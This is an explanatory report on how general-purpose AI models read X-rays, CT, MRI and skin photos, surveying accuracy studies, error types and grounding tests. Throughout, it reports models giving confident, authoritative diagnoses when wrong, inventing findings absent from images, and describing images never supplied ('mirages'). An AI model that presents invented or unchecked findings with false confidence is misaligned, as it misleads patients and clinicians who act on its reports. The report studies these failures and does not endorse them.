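# General-Purpose Language Models Reading Medical Scans: Confidence, Error and Knowing When to Stop

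## What happens when a general-purpose model reads a scan

General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, accept images as well as text. Patients and some clinicians upload images from X-rays, computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ask what is wrong. The reply usually reads like a fluent radiology report, whether or not the model has read the image correctly. Researchers have studied how often these readings are wrong, whether models are less confident when they are wrong, and how a system could recognize cases it should pass to a human.

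### One CT image, five replies

Early in 2026 the journal *Algorithms* published a small experiment by Milan Toma of New York Institute of Technology, with the medical student Sungjoon Hong and the engineer Mihir Matalia. They gave the same CT image of a head to five general-purpose models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 Extended, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. According to *Not All AI is Built to Diagnose* (Campo, 2026), the institute's own account of the work, the team asked each model to proceed as a radiologist would, by naming the imaging technique, locating the abnormality, giving a main diagnosis with its supporting features, and listing alternatives. The image showed an ischemic stroke on the left side, an area of brain that had lost its blood supply. The team deliberately chose an easy case to test whether the models met a minimum standard.

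All five models recognized the image as a CT scan of the brain. Four diagnosed an ischemic stroke near the left middle cerebral artery, one of the main vessels supplying the brain. The fifth, which Campo does not name, diagnosed a bleed on the opposite side. Confusing the two is one of the most serious mistakes a reader of head CTs can make, because doctors treat many ischemic strokes with drugs that dissolve clots, and those drugs can make a bleed in the brain far worse.

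The four models with the right diagnosis still disagreed about when the stroke had begun, which other regions it affected, whether there was calcification, and what else the image might show. More disagreements emerged when the researchers had every model grade all five replies, including its own. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) report that one model read the image as an acute infarct with mass effect (tissue that has just died and is swelling against its surroundings), while another read it as a chronic infarct with atrophy (an old injury around which the brain has shrunk). The second model marked the other replies down over this point.

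Only one of the five included an appropriate safety disclaimer, which fits a wider trend. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* describes a study by Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford and colleagues, who found that such warnings became much less common between 2022 and 2025 and are now rare.

Campo puts the result at a 20 percent rate of fundamental diagnostic error, but one failure in five is too little data for a useful estimate. A standard 95% interval runs from about 4% to about 62%, and even that treats the five products as random draws from a larger pool and lets one image stand for all head CTs. The team deliberately left out a radiologist's reading as a yardstick because they did not want to produce accuracy figures that companies could quote selectively. Without that reading, nobody can score the finer disagreements. If one model dates the stroke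 to this morning and another to last year, at least one of them is wrong, but the experiment cannot show which. Toma and colleagues conclude that autonomous diagnosis requires validated, task-specific systems. That may well be right, but one image is not enough evidence for it. The case does show that a leading model of early 2026 could fail badly on a plain example. Toma's explanation, quoted by Campo, is that these models "generate explanations that sound authoritative" even when the underlying interpretation is wrong.

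### From pixels to sentences

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It usually has two main parts: a vision encoder that extracts features from the image, and a language model that interprets them to write the response. *Where Are We Now?*, an April 2026 paper that tested such models on CT scans for bleeding in the brain, describes this arrangement.

The encoder typically begins by cutting the image into small squares. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, cut into squares 16 pixels wide, gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The encoder turns each square into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts each list using the others, so that the numbers for a dark patch on the left can reflect the absence of one on the right. A connecting layer then converts these lists into the format the language model uses for tokens, which are the words and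 pieces of words that make up its text. The language model then processes the scan as extra tokens alongside the user's question.

The language model now calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, how probable it is that this token comes next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If the reply consists of tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, then

P(reply | image, question) = P(w₁ | image, question) × P(w₂ | w₁, image, question) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, image, question) × …

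A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At higher values, the same image and question can produce different replies. *Zero-Shot Multi-modal Large Language Model v.s. Supervised Deep Learning* (2025), which compared models on types of brain hemorrhage, used a low value of 0.1 to keep the answers consistent.

No step in this loop compares the finished sentence with the scan. The image tokens affect the probability of each word, but so does what the model has learned from text about what head CT reports usually contain. Each word also affects the ones after it. Once the model has written "hemorrhage", the most likely continuation is a description of a hemorrhage, with plausible features and sensible advice about what to do next. An early error can therefore lead to a whole coherent report based on it. Models that write out a long chain of reasoning first have more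 opportunity to revise an early conclusion, though they generate the reasoning in the same way.

Information can also be lost before the model writes any text. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), from the company Harrison.ai, describes the conventional training sequence. Engineers adapt a language model to the subject, then train the encoder by contrastive learning. This rewards the encoder for giving similar numbers to a picture and its matching description, and dissimilar numbers to mismatched pairs. Finally, they join the two parts and tune them on questions and answers. An encoder trained to match pictures with descriptions is less likely to keep details that don't help with matching.

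Researchers at the University of Southern California (2024) searched about 80,000 captioned radiology images for pairs that a biomedical encoder represented almost identically but a second encoder, DINOv2, represented as clearly different. They reasoned that at least one image in each pair had probably lost relevant detail in the encoding. If two scans reach the language model as nearly the same numbers, the model can't tell them apart, however much medical knowledge it has. Developers have worked on this weakness since that September 2024 test. Mall and colleagues, for instance, train their encoder on descriptions that read alike but differ in some clinically decisive way.

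### What the upload leaves out

Much of the information a radiologist uses is often missing before the model's encoder processes the image. A head CT is a stack of slices. A radiologist scrolls through all of them, changes the brightness settings to look at brain and bone in turn, opens earlier scans for comparison and reads why the doctor asked for the examination. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, divides the job into identifying the findings and then combining them with the clinical context to reach an overall impression. A person using a chatbot often supplies only one screenshot and a short question.

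The screenshot also lacks a scale. Doctors commonly estimate the volume of a bleed in the brain with the formula ABC/2, in which A is the longest diameter of the bleed, B is the width at right angles to it, and C is its height, which they calculate from the number and thickness of the slices. An ordinary JPEG includes neither the pixel spacing nor the slice thickness, so none of the three lengths can be calculated in centimeters. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, from May 2026, GPT-5 could not determine absolute volume for this reason. It seemed to rely instead on the rough shape and extent of the bleed, and its estimates bore some relation to the reference measurements. The images still appeared to add something useful to the patients' tabulated clinical data.

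Clinical history also affects a model's diagnoses. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, a January 2026 test of seven vision-language models, found that adding clinical information greatly improved overall accuracy but turned some correct diagnoses into incorrect ones. This complicates comparisons between chatbots and radiologists, because a radiologist at a workstation has better information as well as better training, and would presumably do worse with one screenshot and no history.

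### Specialist imaging models

Hospitals already use another kind of AI on scans, the specialist imaging model, which is trained and tested for a defined task such as finding wrist fractures on X-rays. It learns from images that experts have labeled, and its output is typically a number, such as a 0.87 probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, which the software compares with a threshold. A pneumonia detector cannot write a persuasive account of a disease outside its task, but it also cannot report one that is present. Mall and colleagues write that their company's current products detect a predefined list of findings very accurately but help with only one part of a radiologist's work.

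Researchers can test a system built for one fixed task on a known group of patients and count its mistakes. No comparable figure exists for a model that accepts a photograph of a rash, a tax form or a brain scan. OpenAI described GPT-4V, an early general-purpose model with image input, as imperfect at medical imaging and unfit for any medical function in a document accompanying the model, according to *Revolution or risk?* (2024). Direct comparisons from that period favored specialist systems. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were all worse than conventional trained networks at classifying hemorrhages by type. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result doesn't show how well current models perform.

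The practical difference between a general-purpose language model and a specialist classifier is that somebody has measured the classifier's errors on the job it does. Toma and Yusupov instead distinguish "probabilistic language models" from "deterministic classification algorithms", which seems the wrong distinction. A language model with the randomness turned off also gives largely the same answer to the same input, a classifier's output is itself a probability, and Toma and Yusupov concede that both are fundamentally statistical tools.

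Even those measurements often don't hold on data from elsewhere. Toma and Yusupov cite a review in which most radiology algorithms lost at least some performance on external data. They also cite work on fracture detectors that performed poorly on children's wrists, where growth plates make the anatomy look different. An accurate tool also doesn't guarantee healthier patients. *AI Tools Show Limited Impact on Stroke Outcomes at Already-Optimized Centers* (Mann, 2026) describes a study comparing 205 stroke patients treated before a busy stroke center adopted several AI tools with 671 treated afterwards. Adoption was not significantly associated with better outcomes. The center was already fast, and Maria Sanmartin, who led the study, expects larger benefits where specialists are scarce.

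Developers are also beginning to combine the two kinds of system. Harrison.Rad 1.5 is a language model trained for radiology on about 6.5 million studies. Its makers have not obtained clearance for clinical use. Toma and Yusupov describe set-ups in which a chatbot passes the scan to a specialist imaging model and writes up the result.

### Measuring a reading

Researchers score a reader, human or machine, against a reference standard, which is the diagnosis or label they treat as correct. The standard may come from a biopsy, a later scan or the agreement of several radiologists, and it can be wrong. Researchers usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the reader flags, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the reader clears.

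Toma and Yusupov use the example of a pneumonia detector with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 90 |
| Cleared | 5 | 810 |

The detector flags 185 people, of whom 95 (51%) are ill. If only 10 of the 1,000 had pneumonia, about 9% of those flagged would be ill, at the same sensitivity and specificity. Toma and Yusupov argue that a doctor cannot tell from sensitivity and specificity whether a particular flagged patient is ill. The doctor cannot be certain, but can combine these figures with how common the disease is to get the odds of illness, which doctors routinely act on.

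Sensitivity and specificity can each be misleading alone. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, a February 2026 study, tested ChatGPT-5 on X-rays of the area around the roots of teeth. Sensitivity was 87.5%, but specificity was 12.5%, so the model also found disease in 87.5% of the healthy cases. Because it flagged diseased and healthy cases at the same rate, a positive answer on these numbers did not help show whether disease was present.

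Stated confidence is the certainty a model reports with its answer, either as a number ("90% sure") or in words ("clearly consistent with"). A language model generates it token by token, like the rest of the reply. The model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 90% are right 90% of the time. Checking this requires comparing its answers with a reference standard.

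### The argument for danger

The case that general-purpose models are dangerous readers of scans comes down to four premises.

1. The model is often wrong on the kinds of images that people show it.
2. Its confidence does not mark its errors: it sounds as sure when wrong as when right.
3. It seldom declines to answer when it should.
4. People act on what it tells them.

Each claim has to be tested, and each can hold for one model and task but fail for another. The first, for example, depends on the task. AuntMinnie's *LLMs excel at scoliosis detection on spine x-rays* reports on a test of five models, including Grok 4 and ChatGPT 4o. The models detected a curved spine on X-rays with up to 94% accuracy but struggled to identify narrowing of the lower spinal canal on MRI.

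The third claim may be too strong, at least for text. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) put 50 medical questions to four models with half of the user's last message removed. No model gave an overconfident answer to 26 of the questions, one model did on 8, two on 8, three on 5 and all four on 3. In total, 51 of the 200 answers, about a quarter, were overconfident. That is a lot when half the message is missing, but most answers were not overconfident. The rate depended on who judged the answers, and none of the questions involved images.

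The premises work together, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let e be the share of readings that are wrong, d the share of those wrong readings that the model withholds, and a the share of the remaining wrong answers that people act on. The share of all readings that end with someone acting on an error is then

e × (1 − d) × a

With invented values of 30% for e, 10% for d and 50% for a, the result is 13.5%. The model's confidence affects a. If the model sounded doubtful when it was wrong, people could discount those answers and keep the others, and a would fall even if the model were no more accurate. Better accuracy lowers e directly, but it may also raise a, because someone who has seen a model be right many times may stop checking.

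## How accurate general-purpose models are on medical images

The first premise of the argument for danger is that general-purpose models are often wrong on medical images. Whether that is true depends on the model, its date and, above all, the task. In mid-2025 the leading models failed most of the difficult cases researchers gave them. Scores have since risen a lot, but unevenly. In the autumn of 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, answered exam-style questions about medical images better than its predecessors, but it still misdiagnosed most of the melanomas in a test on skin photographs.

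### Fifty hard cases

A team at Ashoka University in India built *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a test of difficult images (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). The team collected cases from radiologists and trainees at several institutions, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT images, 13 X-rays and 13 MRI images. Each case had to have one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Readers named the single most specific diagnosis they could. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

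Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. In August 2025, the team gave the same images to five general-purpose models three times each, using the ordinary web interfaces with reasoning modes switched on. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, OpenAI's o3 23%, Grok 4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference when the team ran GPT-5 through its API (the interface developers use to send requests from their own software). The model scored 25% at low reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, although the average wait grew from about 10 seconds to 66.

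These figures do not measure error rates in everyday use, because the team wanted cases that separate experts from novices. Doctors training in radiology got fewer than half of them right. Many of the scans that patients upload must be normal or show something common, and a chatbot's error rate on those could be much lower. RadLE also does not measure false alarms in healthy people, because every case has something to diagnose. The team also told the models not to express any uncertainty, so a model gained nothing by answering that it was unsure.

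Datta and colleagues also read the reasoning that the models wrote out, and sorted the mistakes into three kinds:

- Perceptual errors are failures of seeing. The model misses a visible abnormality, reports one that is not there, or puts a real one in the wrong place.
- Interpretive errors come after that. The model describes a finding correctly but attaches it to the wrong disease, or settles on a diagnosis too early.
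- Communication errors are contradictions between the findings and the conclusion. GPT-5 noted signs of over-inflated lungs on one chest X-ray, then called the X-ray normal.

In one case, a perceptual error led GPT-5 to a serious misdiagnosis. The image was a urogram, an X-ray taken after dye has passed through the kidneys. It showed a ureterocele on the left, where the lower end of the tube that drains the kidney had ballooned into the bladder. Radiologists could see this clearly, but GPT-5 did not mention it. It reported many cysts in a spider-like pattern, although both kidneys were normal, and diagnosed autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease. This disease is serious and inherited, so a family who believed the diagnosis might also worry about the patient's children. The diagnosis was reasonable given the nonexistent cysts, so someone reading only the text would have had no grounds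 to doubt it.

The paper gives examples of each kind of error but does not count how often each occurs, so it does not establish which is the most common. A model's written reasoning also may not faithfully reflect what led it to its answer, and Datta and colleagues call the patterns they describe tendencies rather than mechanisms.

The scores were soon out of date. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported on November 20, 2025 that Google's new model scored 51% on the same 50 cases through the web interface and averaged 57% through the API at a high reasoning setting. The model correctly diagnosed an acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a bowel folded into itself. It located the swollen appendix, described the inflamed fat around it, and ruled out several conditions that look similar before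 answering.

So the best score by a general-purpose model had nearly doubled in little more than three months. But the claim in the title is weaker than it sounds, because the model's lead over the trainees, 51% to 45%, could easily be luck. There were only four trainees, and on 50 cases a score of 51% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. The gap between the model and the radiologists, who scored 83%, is too wide to be luck.

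### Exam questions, locations and cell types

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) is the widest comparison of recent models. It tested six general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks covering most of computer vision. The systems were GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. GPT-6 Astra came first in all four medical categories, but how it compared with the reference models varied greatly.

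| Category | The model's task | GPT-6 Astra | Other five systems | Reference model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical understanding | Answer exam-style questions about medical images | 86.0 | 73.9–79.7 | 81.5 | 45.5 |
| 2D medical grounding | Mark a named finding on a chest X-ray | 61.5 | 20.8–58.2 | 81.8 | none given |
| 3D medical grounding | Locate a named structure in a CT volume | 73.9 | 24.4–46.0 | 59.4 | none given |
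| Microscopy and pathology | Find cell nuclei in tissue and name their types | 23.8 | 14.1–23.1 | 57.1 | 82.0 |

Each row has its own scale, so only comparisons along a row mean anything. Medical understanding is the plain percentage of right answers. The two location tasks depend on overlap, which researchers measure as

overlap = area in both the model's region and the correct region ÷ area in either of them

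On chest X-rays, a box counts as a hit if this ratio is at least 0.5. For CT, the score is the average ratio, with volumes in place of areas. For each cell type, the pathology score combines the fraction of that type's nuclei that the model finds with the fraction of the model's labels for that type that are correct. It then averages over the types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

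For medical understanding, the table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general-purpose model from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra's score of 86.0 against 81.5 is therefore an improvement on its predecessor, not evidence that it beats software made for radiology. The other three categories compare it with specialist models, and it is ahead only at finding structures in CT volumes, where the specialist dates from 2024.

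Rasheed and colleagues took the human scores from the benchmarks rather than testing people themselves, and they did not describe who had sat the tests. The human score of 45.5 on exam questions is therefore not an estimate of how well radiologists read scans in their own field, and it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra reads scans nearly twice as well as a doctor.

Good exam results also don't imply that a model can find the abnormality in an image. Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8-Max all score between 78.1 and 79.7 on medical understanding, but at marking findings on chest X-rays, Qwen 3.8-Max scores 58.2 and the other two about 35. This may be partly because the wording and answer options of exam questions contain clues, and models can answer some of these questions correctly without an image. On pathology slides, which few patients will upload, Rasheed and colleagues found that models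 could often outline a nucleus accurately and then give it the wrong type.

GPT-5, from an earlier generation, had a similar profile. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averaged about 95% on sample papers for the US medical licensing exams, but only 44% on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about MRI scans of brain tumors. On mammograms it scored 52% to 64%, while specialist systems exceed 80%.

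### The same X-ray and opposite mistakes

Two models can also fail on the same image in opposite directions. In *Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* (2026), radiologists in İzmir, Turkey, tested five models on a public collection of 3,746 bone X-rays. They used 100 images to settle the wording of the prompt and analyzed the remaining 3,646, of which about half showed a tumor. The reference standard was the tissue diagnosis or, mainly for benign tumors, the agreed opinion of expert radiologists. Each model received one X-ray with the patient's age and sex, and had to state whether there was a lesion and, if so, whether it was benign or malignant. The three large commercial models, which the team ran between December 2025 and March 2026, did as follows:

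| Model | Tumors detected | Normal X-rays cleared | Malignant tumors labeled malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.9% | 91.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 20.1% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 3.8% | 85.1% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest overall accuracy at detection, 80.3%, but it labeled only about 66 of the 228 malignant tumors as malignant. It either missed the others or called them benign. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught most of the cancers, but it reported a lesion on nearly every normal X-ray, where GPT-5.2 would probably have found none. Only about 11% of the images that Claude labeled malignant showed a malignant tumor. MedGemma 4B, a small model that Google adapted for medicine, was less accurate than GPT-5.2 and recognized only 11.4% of the malignant tumors.

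The models may have done worse because they had little room to reason. The prompt ruled out any explanation, and the team capped replies at 300 tokens. But GPT-5 gained little from longer reasoning in RadLE, so these limits may have mattered less than one might expect.

Newer models with nearly equal total scores show the same divergence. Magnus Lynch, a dermatologist, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two photographs of each of 200 skin lesions, one taken through a skin microscope, and asked them to choose one of six diagnoses. All 200 lesions had been biopsied, so even the harmless ones had worried a clinician. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the two models got 84 and 85 right, or 42% each. A small image classifier from 2015, which Lynch had retrained on about 68,000 skin images, got 125 right (62%).

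In one dermatologist's test on photographs of 200 skin lesions, GPT-6 Astra identified all 25 basal cell carcinomas, a common cancer that rarely spreads. It achieved that perfect score partly because it gave the diagnosis so often, to 75 lesions in total. Those included 14 of the 30 melanomas, which are far more dangerous, and it identified only 8 melanomas correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 overdiagnosed actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch, reporting 53 cases when there were 20. It recognized 33 of the 50 ordinary moles, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 16. The test was small and didn't use scans, but it included some of the newest models with any published result of this kind.

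### Seeing a tube and judging its position

Intensive care patients often have a breathing tube in the windpipe, a feeding tube to the stomach, and a central venous catheter (a line into a large vein near the heart). A chest X-ray shows whether each ends in the right place. A breathing tube pushed too far can leave one lung without air.

Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, tested whether models could detect these devices and, separately, whether they could judge the devices' position. They ran GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4,813 chest X-rays in March 2026. GPT-4o was a 2024 version and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is a light, cheap model, so the study does not show how well the best models available at the time would have done. Its main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity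 and specificity. A model that gives every image the same answer scores 0.5, however rare the condition is.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite detected breathing tubes with a balanced accuracy of 0.90. This fell to 0.41 when it judged whether the tube was in the right position, because it flagged 78% of the correctly placed tubes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the position of breathing tubes with 99.2% accuracy but caught none of the misplaced ones. Only 10 of the 1,276 tubes were misplaced, so calling every tube normal would give the same accuracy. Ten cases are also too few to estimate sensitivity. The catheters are better evidence, since 347 of them were out of position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 2% of these, even though its prompt included an instruction to answer "abnormal" when in doubt. GPT-4o caught 16% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite caught 29%, but Gemini also flagged 24% of the well-placed catheters.

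Judging a device's position is hard for people too, at least from a plain JPEG. Two radiologists who co-wrote the study read 377 of the same images on laptops without zooming in. Their balanced accuracy was 0.97 for detecting breathing tubes, but between 0.57 and 0.75 for judging position, depending on the device. The models scored between 0.43 and 0.55 on position. Güzel and colleagues attribute the models' weakness to poor spatial reasoning. To detect a tube, a model only has to recognize a familiar object, but to judge its position, the model has to follow a thin line to its tip and compare the tip with landmarks in the body. Similarly, Rasheed and colleagues found that across computer vision, general-purpose systems trailed most on tasks that need exact geometry or fine expert distinctions.

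Detection also depended on the source of the images. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for breathing tubes dropped from 58% to 14% on 200 X-rays from a Spanish collection.

On CT, accuracy drops just as steeply between questions that sound alike. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) tested four fast decision models in October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. These models return a probability for each possible answer and write no text. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best of the four models reached 0.90 for bleeding in the brain on head CT, 0.59 for a fracture in the neck and 0.54 for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs.

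Finding a bleed on a CT and finding a clot are very different tasks for an image reader, though they sound alike to a patient. Fresh blood in the brain usually shows up as a bright patch, whereas a clot in the lung can be a small gap in a dye-filled vessel that has to be traced from slice to slice. Yang and colleagues' method probably widened the difference. They submitted each slice separately and took the highest probability from any slice as the answer for the whole scan, so no model could follow a vessel, and one false alarm could make the whole scan's answer wrong. A chatbot that can consider several slices together might do better. On text and single-image tasks, chatbot-style versions of three of the models were 3 to 5 points more accurate.

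### The wording, the history and chance

A model's accuracy can change with the wording of the prompt. When Güzel and colleagues tried three prompts on 103 X-rays, GPT-4o detected 32% of the breathing tubes with the shortest prompt and 80% with one that told it to reason step by step. Its sensitivity for feeding tubes ranged from 24% to 85%. Few patients know that phrasing can matter this much, and published accuracy figures usually come from a single prompt that the researchers have carefully refined.

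*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, a January 2026 study from the university hospital RWTH Aachen, showed how much clinical history helps. Two radiologists picked the most telling image from each of 180 examinations, 60 each of X-ray, CT and MRI. The seven models gave the right diagnosis 10.6% of the time from the image alone, and 24.0% of the time when they also had the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The best model, Gemini 2.0, averaged 29.2% over both conditions. The team ran the models between December 2024 and March 2025, so the results are for older models than the publication date suggests.

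The mismatch between how plausible the answers sounded and how accurate they were may have lasted longer. In 74% of the readings, the model reported at least one finding that was absent from the image. Yet radiologists judged 96% of Gemini 2.0's descriptions plausible for the diagnosis it had given, leaving aside whether the findings were really there, so a doctor who checked only whether the report made sense would have approved nearly all of them.

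To measure how consistently a model answers when it gets the same image and prompt again, researchers use Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two runs for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Güzel and colleagues ran 50 X-rays through each model three times at the provider's default settings and measured agreement between runs with κ, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two runs agree on 80% of cases and chance would give 60%, κ is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. For the presence of a feeding tube, κ averaged 0.20 for GPT-4o, 0.38 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A patient who asked GPT-4o twice could easily have received two different answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more consistent, but it was also the model that missed nearly every misplaced catheter, so consistent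 answers are not necessarily correct.

GPT-5's scores on RadLE agreed across runs with an average κ of 0.64. Claude Opus 4.1's κ of about zero, which Datta and colleagues rate as poor reproducibility, seems to be an artifact, because the model scored almost nothing in every run and κ is not very informative when nearly all the scores are identical. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50 in its three API runs. Datta and colleagues take these totals as a sign of stability, but individual answers can change between right and wrong without changing the total much, and a patient depends on the answer for a single case.

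### Why an average says little about one scan

An overall accuracy is a weighted average. If a share p₁ of the test images belongs to a first task, on which the model's accuracy is a₁, and so on for the other tasks, then

overall accuracy = p₁ × a₁ + p₂ × a₂ + p₃ × a₃ + …

A hypothetical model that is right 95% of the time on eight of ten equally common tasks, and 20% of the time on the other two, has an overall accuracy of 80%. That is the right figure for a scan drawn at random from the same mix when nothing else is known about it. Few users are in that position, because they upload a particular scan taken for a particular reason, and the scans people upload don't come in the same proportions as those in a benchmark. If the scan belongs to one of the two weak tasks, the model's answer is probably wrong, but it will read just like a correct one.

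Average accuracy would do less harm if people could tell which tasks models do well and which they do badly, but the obvious rules of thumb fail. Studies disagree about which type of scan models read best. On RadLE, GPT-5 did best on MRI (45%) and worst on CT (22%), while in Aachen the models did best on CT and worst on MRI. Both studies had few images of each type, which is another reason not to generalize from them. Doing well on one question also doesn't mean a model will do well on a closely related one, as the tubes and catheters show, or on one that looks easier. GPT-6 Astra outperforms a specialist model at locating structures in a three-dimensional CT volume, but scores 20 points below a specialist model at marking findings on a flat chest X-ray.

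Doctors' competence is also uneven, but patients roughly know what each specialist does, and a dermatologist who receives a brain scan will normally send it to someone else. A chatbot uses the same interface for everything, so the interface doesn't show patients which kinds of image it reads poorly.

### Whether progress will remove the problem

General-purpose models are improving quickly, so these results may soon be out of date. Scores on RadLE nearly doubled within months. Florea and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 10 to 40 points higher than GPT-4o on mammography tasks. In the September 2026 comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 at locating structures in CT volumes, while the next best system scored 46.0. The Aachen figures do not describe today's models, and the 20-point deficit on chest X-rays could disappear within one or two new releases.

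The objection is right about average accuracy but less convincing about the spread between tasks, because some tasks have improved faster than others. The model that leads by 28 points at locating structures in CT leads by less than one point in pathology, where all six systems scored between 14 and 24. Lynch's test and the near-chance result for lung clots are both from October 2026. If the invented model above improved to 100% on its eight strong tasks and stayed the same on the other two, its overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 84%. Its answers on the two weak tasks would be no more accurate, but people might trust them more.

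General-purpose models might also compensate for their weaknesses by using other software. Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra marked findings on medical images better with tools, and they suggest that general-purpose systems should pass work that needs exact measurement or rare expertise to specialist models. This could help a great deal where a good specialist model exists, but the general-purpose model would still have to recognize which scans to pass on, and it is unclear whether it can.

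A clinical accuracy study takes months to run, write and publish, and by then companies have often replaced the models it tested. Faster progress makes this delay a bigger problem. The study of tubes and catheters, published in May 2026, tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. None of the tests described here includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. These models may well be better at most of the tasks, but a patient who shows one of them a chest CT today cannot look up how often it misses a clot.

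## Whether the answer comes from the image

An accuracy score counts right answers without showing how the model reached them. A chatbot may answer "pneumonia" because the X-ray shows pneumonia, or because the question mentions a cough and a fever. Grounding is the dependence of the answer on what the supplied image shows. Researchers test it by keeping the question fixed and changing the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define it as an average over questions and images:

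grounding = average distance between P(answer | question, image) and P(answer | question, another image)

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero for a model whose answers stay the same whatever image it receives.

An ungrounded answer can be right and a grounded one wrong, so it helps to keep three failures apart:

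- Misreading a real image. The model uses the image but gets it wrong, for instance by taking a normal shadow for a tumor.
- Answering from the wording of the question, or from what is common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have earned its 99.2% accuracy on the position of breathing tubes this way, since misplaced tubes were so rare.
- Describing an image that is not there. The file never reaches the model, which reports what the file shows anyway.

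A better vision encoder would reduce misreadings, but it would not help a model that answers from the wording of the question or has received no image.

### Describing an image that is not there

*Mirage*, a March 2026 paper by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford, defines a mirage as a confident description of a missing image. It distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds invented details to an input that exists.

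The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions in 20 categories, from medicine and biology to art and geography. Every question asks about an image that isn't provided, so a model that bases its answers on images should ask for it. The researchers sent the questions without further instructions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then checked each reply for any mention of a missing image or sign of uncertainty. On average, more than 60% of the replies contained neither. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which is common in such tests, this rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

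The invented findings were detailed. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray, describing clear lungs and a normal heart. Gemini 3 Pro reported an acute stroke on a brain MRI and named the artery. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the textbook features of that tissue.

These rates come from the models' APIs. Asadi and colleagues found that the models noticed the missing image more often in the ordinary chat apps, but that a line stating that the message had one attachment brought the mirages back. The rates also depend on the questions. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and *Introducing GPT-5* reports that the older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on. A mirage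 rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and the 60% is not the chance that a given chatbot will invent a scan.

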